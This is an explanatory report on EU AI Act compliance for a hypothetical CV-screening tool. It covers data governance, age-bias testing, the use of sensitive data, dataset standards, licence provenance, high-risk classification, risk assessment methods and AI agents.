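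| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | No nurses' CVs, so no sales to hospitals yet |

Most, but not all, of this corresponds to the eight steps. Article 10 requires the provider to address the origin of the data, while the right to use the data comes from the other laws. Article 10 also doesn't expressly mention frozen versions, although a provider without them would find it hard to show that its documentation describes the data it used.

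Point (d) may matter most for this tool. An invitation to interview records a recruiter's decision, possibly a hurried one, rather than the applicant's suitability. If recruiters overlooked good applicants with career gaps, the labels record those applicants as bad matches, and even a tool that predicts the labels perfectly will repeat the mistake. Point (f) emphasises systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, and the CV tool could easily become one. Recruiters would interview the applicants it ranks highly, those interviews would become the next year's labels, and applicants at the bottom would have no chance to show that the ranking was wrong.

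Paragraph 3 requires datasets that are relevant to the intended purpose and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. Their statistical properties must also be appropriate for the people on whom the system is intended to be used. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these requirements. Paragraph 4 requires the data to account for the setting in which the system is intended to be used, so a tool built on French CVs may need Polish ones before it is sold in Poland. For a system developed without training a model, such as a set of hand-written rules, the requirements apply only to the testing data.

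None of these paragraphs contains a number, so the provider has to decide how representative is "sufficiently" representative and be ready to defend its answer to an authority. Customers may see little of the reasoning, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the datasets and the tool's performance on particular groups only "when appropriate". An employer that wants that information should require it in the contract.

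### Over-50s in the data and in the results

People over 50 make up 24% of the employer's applicants but 12% of the seller's training data, in another invented example. They appear at half their share. The employer then tries the tool on 2,500 past applications:

| | Applicants | Pass the screen | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 600 | 126 | 21% |
| 50 or under | 1,900 | 570 | 30% |

Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning of possible employment discrimination. The 1978 federal guidelines behind the rule cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so applying it to age would go beyond the guidelines even in the United States. EU law sets no such ratio. It prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts an age group at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim and by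 means that are appropriate and necessary.

This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 0.83, well below equality, though the true ratio could be slightly above four-fifths. In a trial of only 100 applicants, 5 of 24 older people and 23 of 76 others might pass. The ratio would be almost the same, at 0.69, but the interval would run from 0.29 to 1.6, too wide to show whether older people are less likely to pass.

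The gap also doesn't prove that the tool treats older people worse than similar younger ones. Suppose 40% of applicants of any age pass for one kind of job and 15% pass for another. If 60% of the younger applicants but only 24% of the older ones apply for the first kind, the overall pass rates will be 30% and 21%. So the employer has to compare people who applied for the same job. It might then ask whether the job with the lower pass rate has a requirement that it doesn't need. A reassuring ratio can also mislead, since a tool can pass enough older people overall while rejecting nearly all of them for the best-paid posts.

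Older applicants' CVs make up 12% of the 32,000, or 3,840, which may well be enough to learn from, and a group's size does not determine how accurately a tool ranks it. If the labels come from recruiters who passed over older applicants, doubling the number of older applicants' CVs gives the tool twice as many examples of the same prejudice. The seller could test this by having experienced recruiters relabel a few hundred CVs with the dates hidden. If the new labels favour older applicants much more often than the old ones did, the old labels are the problem.

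Whether the data is representative also depends on the group it is compared with. For a customer with very few applicants over 50, 12% could be too many. Article 10 refers to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so the seller has to decide who they are before it can call its data representative. The employer can then check whether its own applicants resemble them.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

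Testing by ethnicity is harder because the seller must know applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The list of protected categories, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, covers race and ethnicity, political, religious and philosophical views, trade union membership, health, genetic data, biometric data that identify someone, and a person's sex life or sexual orientation. Age isn't on the list, so the over-50s test needs only an ordinary legal basis. A test for bias against disabled applicants would usually need health data, which is on the list.

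The original AI Act created an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as employers, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the wider scope on the grounds that deployers' actions and systems outside the high-risk class can also cause bias. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and keeps certain groups from getting them.

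Firms may use the data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and all six of these conditions must hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the firm applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people under a duty of confidentiality have access, and the firm documents that access.
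- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm's processing records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The ban on sharing complicates testing of the CV tool, because the employer holds the applicants' data and the seller employs the engineers. Read literally, the ban stops the employer from sending the seller a file of applicants with their ethnicity. The employer would have to run the test itself and report only totals, such as the pass rate for each group, and very small groups would need care because a total can identify someone. The deletion rule adds a further difficulty, because the seller will want to repeat the test after every update but can't keep an ethnicity column indefinitely for possible later use.

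Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data, but firms still have to obtain it. Few CVs state ethnicity, and applicants may not want to disclose theirs to an employer that is about to judge them. Guessing ethnicity from surnames is crude and may itself produce sensitive data. A voluntary questionnaire, kept apart from the application, is probably the best option, although the people who answer it may differ from those who don't.

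Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no duty to test for bias. From December 2027, however, Article 10 will require the seller to examine its data for bias. Article 4a sits in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the seller has permission more than sixteen months before the duty begins. According to recital 9, lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare. Deployers get the permission without a matching duty. Letting so many more firms handle this data does real harm to privacy, but it seems justified because a firm that never looks at ethnicity can discriminate for years without noticing.

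### EN 18284, the unfinished dataset standard

A European standard should eventually supply figures and methods for the vague terms in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft, prEN 18284, sets requirements for creating and managing datasets and defines ways to measure their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by James Davenport, who convened the working group, outlines a June 2025 version that ran from planning through raw data and annotations to the release, maintenance and retirement of a dataset. That version treated poisoned and biased annotations separately from poisoned and biased raw data, which is sensible, since an accurate CV can carry an unfair label. Davenport also asked for help with the harder problem of standardising phrases like "strictly necessary".

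The draft does not yet give firms legal certainty. On 10 July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that the draft had gone to the European Commission along with a separate one on bias, prEN 18283, and that both should go out for public consultation in September. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal.

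The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have shortened the remaining steps to publication. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well, with comments left for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias, and that critics fear a smaller drafting circle will weaken consensus. That worry is fair for a standard about who counts as adequately represented, because the first published version may contain choices that many commenters opposed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, the Commission reviews the standard and must cite it in the Official Journal before it gives a presumption of conformity.

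The seller can't wait for all that if it wants a tool ready by late 2027. It can start with CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that maps the European rules and related standards. Danish Standards' *Data life cycle framework* (2024), the Danish edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 8183, divides work on data into stages from acquisition to decommissioning. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2025) covers measures of data quality and how to report them, and its *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) covers the organisational processes. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity, but a seller that already measures completeness and records data lineage should have little to rebuild when EN 18284 is published.

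### How reliable provenance records are

Firms that build on public datasets often trust the licence on the download page, but these licences are unreliable. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies the sources of AI training data, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. The datasets were mostly for adapting language models to particular tasks. On popular hosting sites, licence omission rates exceeded 70% and error rates exceeded 50%. The errors often made a licence look more permissive than its author had intended, so a firm that relied on it could believe it had commercial rights it did not have.

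Hosting sites have changed since that audit, but later work found deeper problems. In a 2025 conference paper, the same initiative examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third carried restrictive licences themselves, yet more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. A dataset's creator can put a permissive licence on a collection without having the right to license its contents on those terms. The seller should therefore record the terms of the original source as well as those of the copy it downloaded.

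Licence terms also get lost as datasets and models are reused. James Jewitt and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets and models on the hosting site Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms and relicensed the result permissively. The same group's 2026 audit found that about 96% of the permissively licensed datasets and models it examined lacked the licence text, which most permissive licences require anyone passing on a copy to include. Some of these omissions are technicalities that no rights holder will pursue, and a missing file is much less serious than a forbidden use. But the audits cover public datasets and models, which outsiders can check. Nobody has done anything comparable inside firms, where the original contract may be in a former employee's inbox.

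### Building on a model whose data nobody will show you

The seller can document its own 40,000 applications thoroughly and still know very little about most of the text used to train its tool, because the developer of the underlying language model used a vast amount of material that the seller will never see.

The AI Act gives the seller two sources of information. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The summary names the main public datasets and the internet domains from which the developer took the most content, and indicates whether the developer used its customers' data or the output of other AI models. It gives sizes in very broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces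 of words). Developers must also give firms that build on their models documentation about the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods. This duty doesn't cover most open-source models.

The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work. The seller of the CV tool can learn from it that the training data included a lot of text from job sites or little Polish, but not how the training text portrayed older workers. The summary also does not reliably show whether the data included a public test that the seller plans to use, which would make a good score mean little. The seller can still use the summary to ask the developer better questions.

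It is unclear how far Article 10 makes the seller responsible for the developer's data. The article clearly covers the applications that the seller uses to train and test its own ranking component. If it also covered every web page used to train the language model, hardly anyone could lawfully build a high-risk system on a bought model, so a narrower reading seems more likely. The Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act, which may settle the question.

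Even if the seller can't inspect the training data, it can test the tool for age bias. It could take 500 CVs, make two copies of each that differ only in the graduation year, and run both through the tool. If age has no effect, the older version should rank lower in about half the pairs, leaving ties aside. If it ranks lower in 290 of 500 pairs, chance is an unlikely cause, and the seller has to correct the ranking or choose another model, even without knowing what in the training data caused the bias. Such tests find only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and the seller has to repeat them whenever the developer changes the model.

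### An assistant that searches company files

A firm can also lose control of data it has held for years. Many firms now give staff an AI assistant that answers questions from internal documents. The software builds a searchable index of the firm's files. When an employee asks a question, it finds the most relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. A well-designed assistant uses only files that the employee already has permission to open, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does.

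In many firms, employees have permission to open far more files than anyone intended. Suppose that in 2019 somebody saved a spreadsheet of possible redundancies in a folder that all 8,000 employees can read. Nobody found it for years because nobody knew to look. Then an employee asks the firm's AI assistant whether their department is safe, and it quotes the spreadsheet. The assistant stayed within the employee's access rights, but those rights were too broad. A worse design lets the assistant read everything through one powerful account, so that even correctly restricted files can leak.

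Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not usually apply to an assistant for general office questions, because such an assistant is not usually a high-risk system. The GDPR's duty to keep personal data secure does apply, and firms can mostly fix overly broad access to files through ordinary data ownership. Each owner reviews who can open their folders, starting with pay, health and disciplinary files, and deletes what the firm no longer needs. Until an owner has done this, the firm can leave that owner's folders out of the assistant's search index. Before launch, a tester with an ordinary employee's account should spend an afternoon asking the assistant for salaries, medical notes and the chief executive's contract.

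Old applications belong near the top of that list. If hiring managers can open them, someone will eventually ask the assistant which of last month's applicants look best. The employer would then be ranking candidates with a tool that nobody had classified, tested or approved for that purpose.

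## Classifying systems and assessing their risks

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a small model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more powerful one that translates canteen menus is not. The classification of an AI office assistant therefore comes into question when an employer starts using it to rank applicants. Most of the Act's duties depend on this classification, which the provider makes alone before sale, usually without an authority checking it first.

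### Two routes to high-risk status

A system can be high-risk because it is a product listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, such as a program that controls a lift's brakes. This applies only if an outside body must assess the product before sale. In July 2026 the European Union added that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience (choosing the music in a lift, for example), service efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

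The CV tool is high-risk under Annex III, which lists particular uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is listed. For employment, point 4(a) covers recruiting and selecting people, and point 4(b) covers managing them afterwards, for example by deciding on promotion or dismissal or by monitoring performance.

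Examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how fine the distinctions are in recruitment:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks applicants against a job description | High-risk | Recruiters use the ranking as a main input |
| Searches job boards for people who match set criteria and returns a shortlist | High-risk | It filters people |
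| Arranges information from CVs in a database that recruiters search | Covered by point 4(a), but exempt | It organises without assessing |
| Schedules interviews | Covered, but exempt | Pure logistics |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts | Not covered | It does not select anyone |
| Helps candidates tailor their own CVs | Not covered | The candidate controls it |

A database search can be hard to distinguish from an automated shortlist. A recruiter who searches an organised database for accountants with five years' experience gets much the same names as one whose tool finds those candidates and returns a list. The difference is presumably that the first recruiter does the filtering. Suppliers will be tempted to describe every shortlist as a database search.

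Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a tool's legal risk classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The CV tool is therefore still high-risk even if the employer's recruiter can overrule every ranking.

### The exemption, and why the CV tool can't have it

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

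- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to one format or detecting duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or linking files.

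The provider does not also have to prove that the system is harmless, but the Commission reads the four conditions narrowly. For example, sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" is more than a procedural task, and recommending a decision about a particular person is more than preparation for that decision.

A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. But the CV tool estimates how well each applicant fits a job, so the seller can't claim the exemption, even if it describes the tool's role as minor.

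Profiling someone other than the applicant also rules out the exemption. The Commission would exempt a program that looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions, but not one that looks for unusual decisions while evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

The seller also cannot avoid this classification by splitting the tool up. If one module extracts skills, another compares them with the job and a third sorts the results, the Commission treats them together as a single system.

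A provider that does claim the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Commission lists four points that the record should contain. For a program that copies information from CVs into a table, it might look like this:

| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Copies education, employers and dates from CVs into a table that recruiters can search |
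| Why Annex III covers it | Recruiters use it to handle job applications, point 4(a) |
| Which condition applies, and why | Narrow procedural task: it changes the format and does not score, order or hide anyone |
| Why it does not profile | It copies what applicants wrote and infers nothing about them |

The last entry becomes false as soon as a developer adds an estimate of each applicant's "seniority", so somebody should reread the record whenever the program changes. The provider has to produce the record whenever an authority asks, and an authority that finds a deliberate misclassification can impose a fine. The Commission also encourages deployers to look up the exemption in the database before they buy.

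All this comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. By early December it had apparently not done so. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also contains mistakes, such as exempting the CV database as a narrow procedural task while citing the provision on preparatory tasks. A provider that relies on one of the examples should keep a dated copy and check it against the final text.

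### How often classification is unclear

Specialists had trouble classifying systems before the guidelines existed. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't determine the class of the remaining 40%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere between 18% and 58%, so a firm with a similar mix that treated every unclear case as high-risk would have more than tripled the number of systems it handled that way.

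The people who classified the systems worked for appliedAI, not for the firms that ran them. Those firms would have known more about the intended use but probably less about the Act. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Marc Hauer and colleagues (2023) had computer scientists and lawyers classify AI products and projects from a German online collection. They estimated that the original 2021 proposal would regulate only about 30% of them, but also found it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

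Both studies are out of date, since the final Act has different wording and an exemption that the 2021 proposal lacked. Newer counts of real systems under the final text are scarce. Classification probably hasn't become easy, given that the Annex III part of the Commission's draft alone runs to some 147 pages. Classification software doesn't remove the difficulty, because it also makes errors.

### The Article 9 process, step by step

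From December 2027, Article 9 will require the seller to run a documented risk management process for as long as the CV tool is in use. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 9 concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it doesn't cover risks to the seller's profits. It covers only risks that the seller can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information for its users.

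Suppose the tool misreads some two-column CVs. It mixes up dates and employers, so those applicants rank lower. The process could go as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Find the foreseeable harms. The seller looks at the intended use and at reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems may bring about. Misread CVs arise in ordinary use. Recruiters who use the ranking to reject people automatically, against the instructions, would be misusing the tool in a way that anyone could predict. The seller also has to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, which matters if customers use the tool for apprenticeships.
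2. Estimate them. In a sample of 1,000 CVs, the tool misreads 40, or 4%. For a customer with 20,000 applications a year, that is about 800 people. If a quarter of them would otherwise have got an interview, 200 people a year lose one.
3. Choose safeguards. Article 9 sets an order: design the risk out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what is left, then inform the deployer and train its staff where appropriate. The seller improves the part of the tool that reads layouts, which halves the misreadings to 400 a year. It adds a check that sends doubtful CVs to a recruiter unranked, and the instructions explain how many to expect.
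4. Test against thresholds set beforehand. The seller decides that the check must catch at least 95% of misread CVs, and that it wants to be 95% confident of this. It assembles 300 CVs that the tool misreads. The check may miss at most 8 of them. Missing 15 would also be a 95% success rate in the sample, but the true rate could then easily be lower.
5. Judge the residual risk. If the check catches 95%, about 20 misread CVs a year still reach the ranking, and perhaps five people lose an interview. The seller must decide whether that is acceptable, both for this hazard and for all hazards together. Five may seem tolerable. Twelve hazards of the same size would cost 60 people an interview.
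6. Repeat. Reports from customers after launch may show that the estimates were wrong.

The seller should record the threshold and the date before it runs the test, because a team that chooses its threshold after seeing 12 misses will find it easy to believe that 96% was always the aim. The estimate in step 2 is weaker than it looks because the seller doesn't know how many applications each customer receives or how many CVs use two columns. It should ask for those figures when it signs a contract.

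Article 9 also leaves "acceptable" undefined. The firm that profits from the launch decides what is acceptable, and it doesn't have to show that judgement to anyone outside beforehand. A European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to help, but it was unfinished in October 2026. Until there is something better, it is probably most useful to state the residual risk as a number of people, as in step 5, because a signatory may hesitate to approve harm to "five applicants a year" when they would have approved a "low" risk without question.

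### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42005

A seller that also works in the United States may already use NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into four functions. The firm sets policies and assigns responsibilities ("govern"), works out what the system is for and whom it could affect ("map"), tests and tracks the risks ("measure"), and decides what to do about them, including whether to go ahead ("manage").

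Much of the evidence for Article 9 would fit under these headings, so the seller needn't repeat the tests. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A firm can follow the framework faithfully, conclude that a serious risk to applicants is worth taking, and record that conclusion. A provider also makes its own judgement under Article 9, but an authority can reject it and order changes.

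ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, focuses on a system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It gives guidance on when to assess these effects, whom to involve, how to document benefits as well as harms, and when to repeat the assessment. This wider assessment could reveal problems that the seller's tests would miss. For example, if 200 employers buy the same CV-screening tool, it may rank the same applicants near the bottom at all 200. No single employer's results would show this, and each rejection might look reasonable by itself.

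Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so auditors can't certify a firm against it, although they can against ISO/IEC 42001.

### Three assessments that firms confuse

The seller's risk file can't stand in for the employer's data protection paperwork, and a fundamental rights assessment is different again:

| | Provider's risk process | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
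|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 9 | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
| Who owes it | Providers of high-risk systems | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data, if the risk to people is likely to be high | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Main question | Is the product safe enough for its purpose? | Is this use of personal data necessary and proportionate, and what could it do to people? | What could this organisation's use of the system do to people's rights? |
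| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |
| Seller of the CV tool | Yes | Very likely, for its own training data | No |
| Private employer | No | Yes | No |

The private employer must already carry out one of the three, the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means, including profiling, and bases decisions on the result that significantly affect them. Ranking thousands of applicants to decide whom to interview fits that description. The requirement probably applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision, since the provision also covers decisions that people base on an automated evaluation.

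In a data protection impact assessment, the employer has to describe the processing, justify it, assess the risks to applicants and set out its safeguards. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms", so the assessment should cover discrimination against applicants over 50 as well as leaked CVs. Some firms check only passwords and retention periods. The employer will need the seller's test results for the assessment, and the AI Act requires deployers to use the information that providers supply.

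Article 27 does not apply to the employer because it is a private company hiring for itself. A town council that bought the same tool would have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment. A private bank would need one for its credit scoring but not for the CV tool. A private company that provides public healthcare would probably need one even for recruitment, because the duty depends on the kind of organisation, not on the service in which it uses the AI.

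The Commission may settle such cases soon. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the assessment and on a notice about which deployers must complete it. Once the template is final, those deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Since July 2026, the AI Act has allowed organisations that must complete both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment to copy relevant parts of the first into the second, or cross-refer to them. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two in a 64-page form but has separate questions on whether each is necessary.

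The gap for private employers is hard to justify by the amount of harm at stake, since a large employer may reject more applicants in a year than most town councils do. Employers can fill much of the gap voluntarily by answering the questions in Article 27: how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Someone with a good data protection assessment at hand could answer these questions in a day or two.

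### What a scoring grid gets wrong

All these assessments involve comparing risks, and many firms do it with a grid. An assessor scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two. The bands might be:

| Score | Likelihood within a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to under 10% | €10,000 to under €100,000 |
| 3 | 10% to under 25% | €100,000 to under €1 million |
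| 4 | 25% to 50% | €1 million to under €10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | €10 million or more |

The grid gives the same score to a 1% chance of losing €10 million (2 × 5 = 10) and a 60% chance of losing €20,000 (5 × 2 = 10). But the expected loss, which is the probability times the amount, is €100,000 for the first risk, more than eight times the €12,000 for the second.

A grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing €9 million has an expected loss of €810,000 but scores only 2 × 4 = 8. A firm that handles the highest scores first would deal with the €20,000 problem before this one.

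This happens because the scores are only ranks. In this grid, a severity of 5 means a loss at least a hundred times as large as a severity of 2 does, though the score is only two and a half times as high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) calculated that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, as they often are, a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

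Grids are still useful. Nobody knows whether the chance of a discrimination lawsuit over the CV tool is 1% or 4%, so an expected loss of exactly €100,000 would be false precision. A grid takes an afternoon, and it gets a lawyer and an engineer to voice their disagreements about the same risk. Expected loss also isn't always the right measure, because a small seller can survive losing €20,000 every year, but a single loss of €10 million would bankrupt it.

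Better bands would also reduce the problem. Suppose each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase, and the assessor adds the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers themselves. A likelihood of 1% to 10% gets 3, and 10% to 100% gets 4. A loss of €10,000 to €100,000 gets 2, and €10 million to €100 million gets 5. The €10 million risk then scores 8 and the €20,000 risk scores 6. On this grid, a risk that scores two points more than another always has the larger expected loss, but a one-point difference does not show which is larger because the bands are so wide.

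A firm with more time can use numerical ranges instead of bands. Its assessors might estimate that a lawsuit has a 0.5% to 4% chance of happening and would cost €2 million to €15 million. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges and calculates how often the loss exceeds what the firm could survive. The result is only as reliable as the ranges, but everyone can see how wide they are.

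A bigger problem with scoring risks in euros is that the score measures the employer's loss rather than the applicant's. An applicant who unfairly misses an interview may never find out or sue, so the harm costs the employer nothing and scores 1. Article 9 and the GDPR are about harm to the applicant. A method the Commission published for EU-funded researchers doesn't measure risk in money. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numeric scores or averaging. Good ratings for privacy therefore can't hide a serious risk of discrimination. The Commission's research department also published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers and ethics experts that carries a notice that it is not official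 EU guidance.

Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has also released a free desktop program for deployers that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Rating each right separately makes the report longer and produces no single ranking of risks. Executives who want one number for the board will find that annoying, but someone has to weigh harm from discrimination against harm to privacy, and it's better to do that openly than by a formula.

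### Whether assessors agree

Two careful people can use the same risk matrix and get different results. David Ball and John Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and travel. Assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which a day of training is unlikely to change.

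Even detailed instructions may not make risk ratings consistent. Security specialists score software flaws with CVSS, a standard that breaks severity into separate questions with written definitions. Julia Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 of its users and found inconsistent answers even for common kinds of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had rated before.

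Neither study covered AI assessments, and direct tests of those seem to be rare. There is little reason to expect AI assessments to do better, because both assessors can inspect a software flaw, but they have to predict the harm that a CV tool might do to applicants' dignity, and their judgment of that harm depends partly on values.

A firm can easily test how consistently its assessors classify systems. Suppose two of them independently classify 100 systems from the AI inventory, and each calls 20 high-risk. They agree on 80 of the 100, but most of those are obviously harmless systems. Of the 30 systems that at least one assessor called high-risk, only 10 were called high-risk by both.

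Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Two people who each pick 20% at random would agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The 20 disputed systems are the useful result. The assessors should explain their reasons to each other so that the firm can clarify any definition they read differently. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, since a risk rated 2 by one assessor and 5 by the other would be recorded as 3.5, which reflects neither assessor's view.

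### Chatbots and agents without a fixed purpose

A chatbot that can do almost any office task is hard to classify by purpose. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose, so a user who applies it to something high-risk may take on a provider's duties. On this view, an employer that ranks job applicants with a chatbot may bear those duties itself.

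The European Commission's draft puts more of the burden on the supplier. If a supplier presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes it. For example, a supplier that forbids recruitment in its terms but shows a recruiter with a ranked list of candidates in its advert would be the provider of a high-risk system. This seems right, because the supplier gains from the advert and knows far more about the product than the customer does.

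The employer's AI inventory therefore needs an entry for each use of the chatbot, not just one for the product. Polishing emails and comparing applicants belong to different risk classes, even though both happen in the same window.

Article 6 classifies systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on. Developers of the most powerful models assess dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice define in advance which systemic risks they will accept, and commit to proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable. These assessments offer little reassurance to the seller of the CV tool, because a model that passes every weapons test can still mark down applicants with career gaps.

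Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, make the purpose even harder to determine. An employer might give an agent access to its calendar, email and database of applications so that it can schedule interviews, which is an exempt use. If a recruiter then tells the agent to fill Friday's slots with the strongest applicants, it has to rank them. The employer is now using the agent to select people, even though nobody has changed the software.

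The Commission would assess such a setup as a whole if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Freshfields describes a limited exception, which covers a component only if it is genuinely separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. A calendar program that receives a list of names and books rooms would qualify, but an agent that chooses the names would not.

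Nobody can list every task that staff will give an agent, so it makes more sense to assess what the agent is able to do. Assessors can go through its permissions one at a time and identify the worst possible use of each. An agent that can email applicants might embarrass the firm by sending one message to the wrong person, but it could also send 3,000 rejections that can't be undone, so a person should approve any bulk message. Long tasks need extra caution because the chance of at least one error grows with each action. If each action has a 1% chance of error, independently of the others, a task of 50 actions has about a 40% chance of at least one. Each new connection, such as one to the payroll system, needs another assessment.

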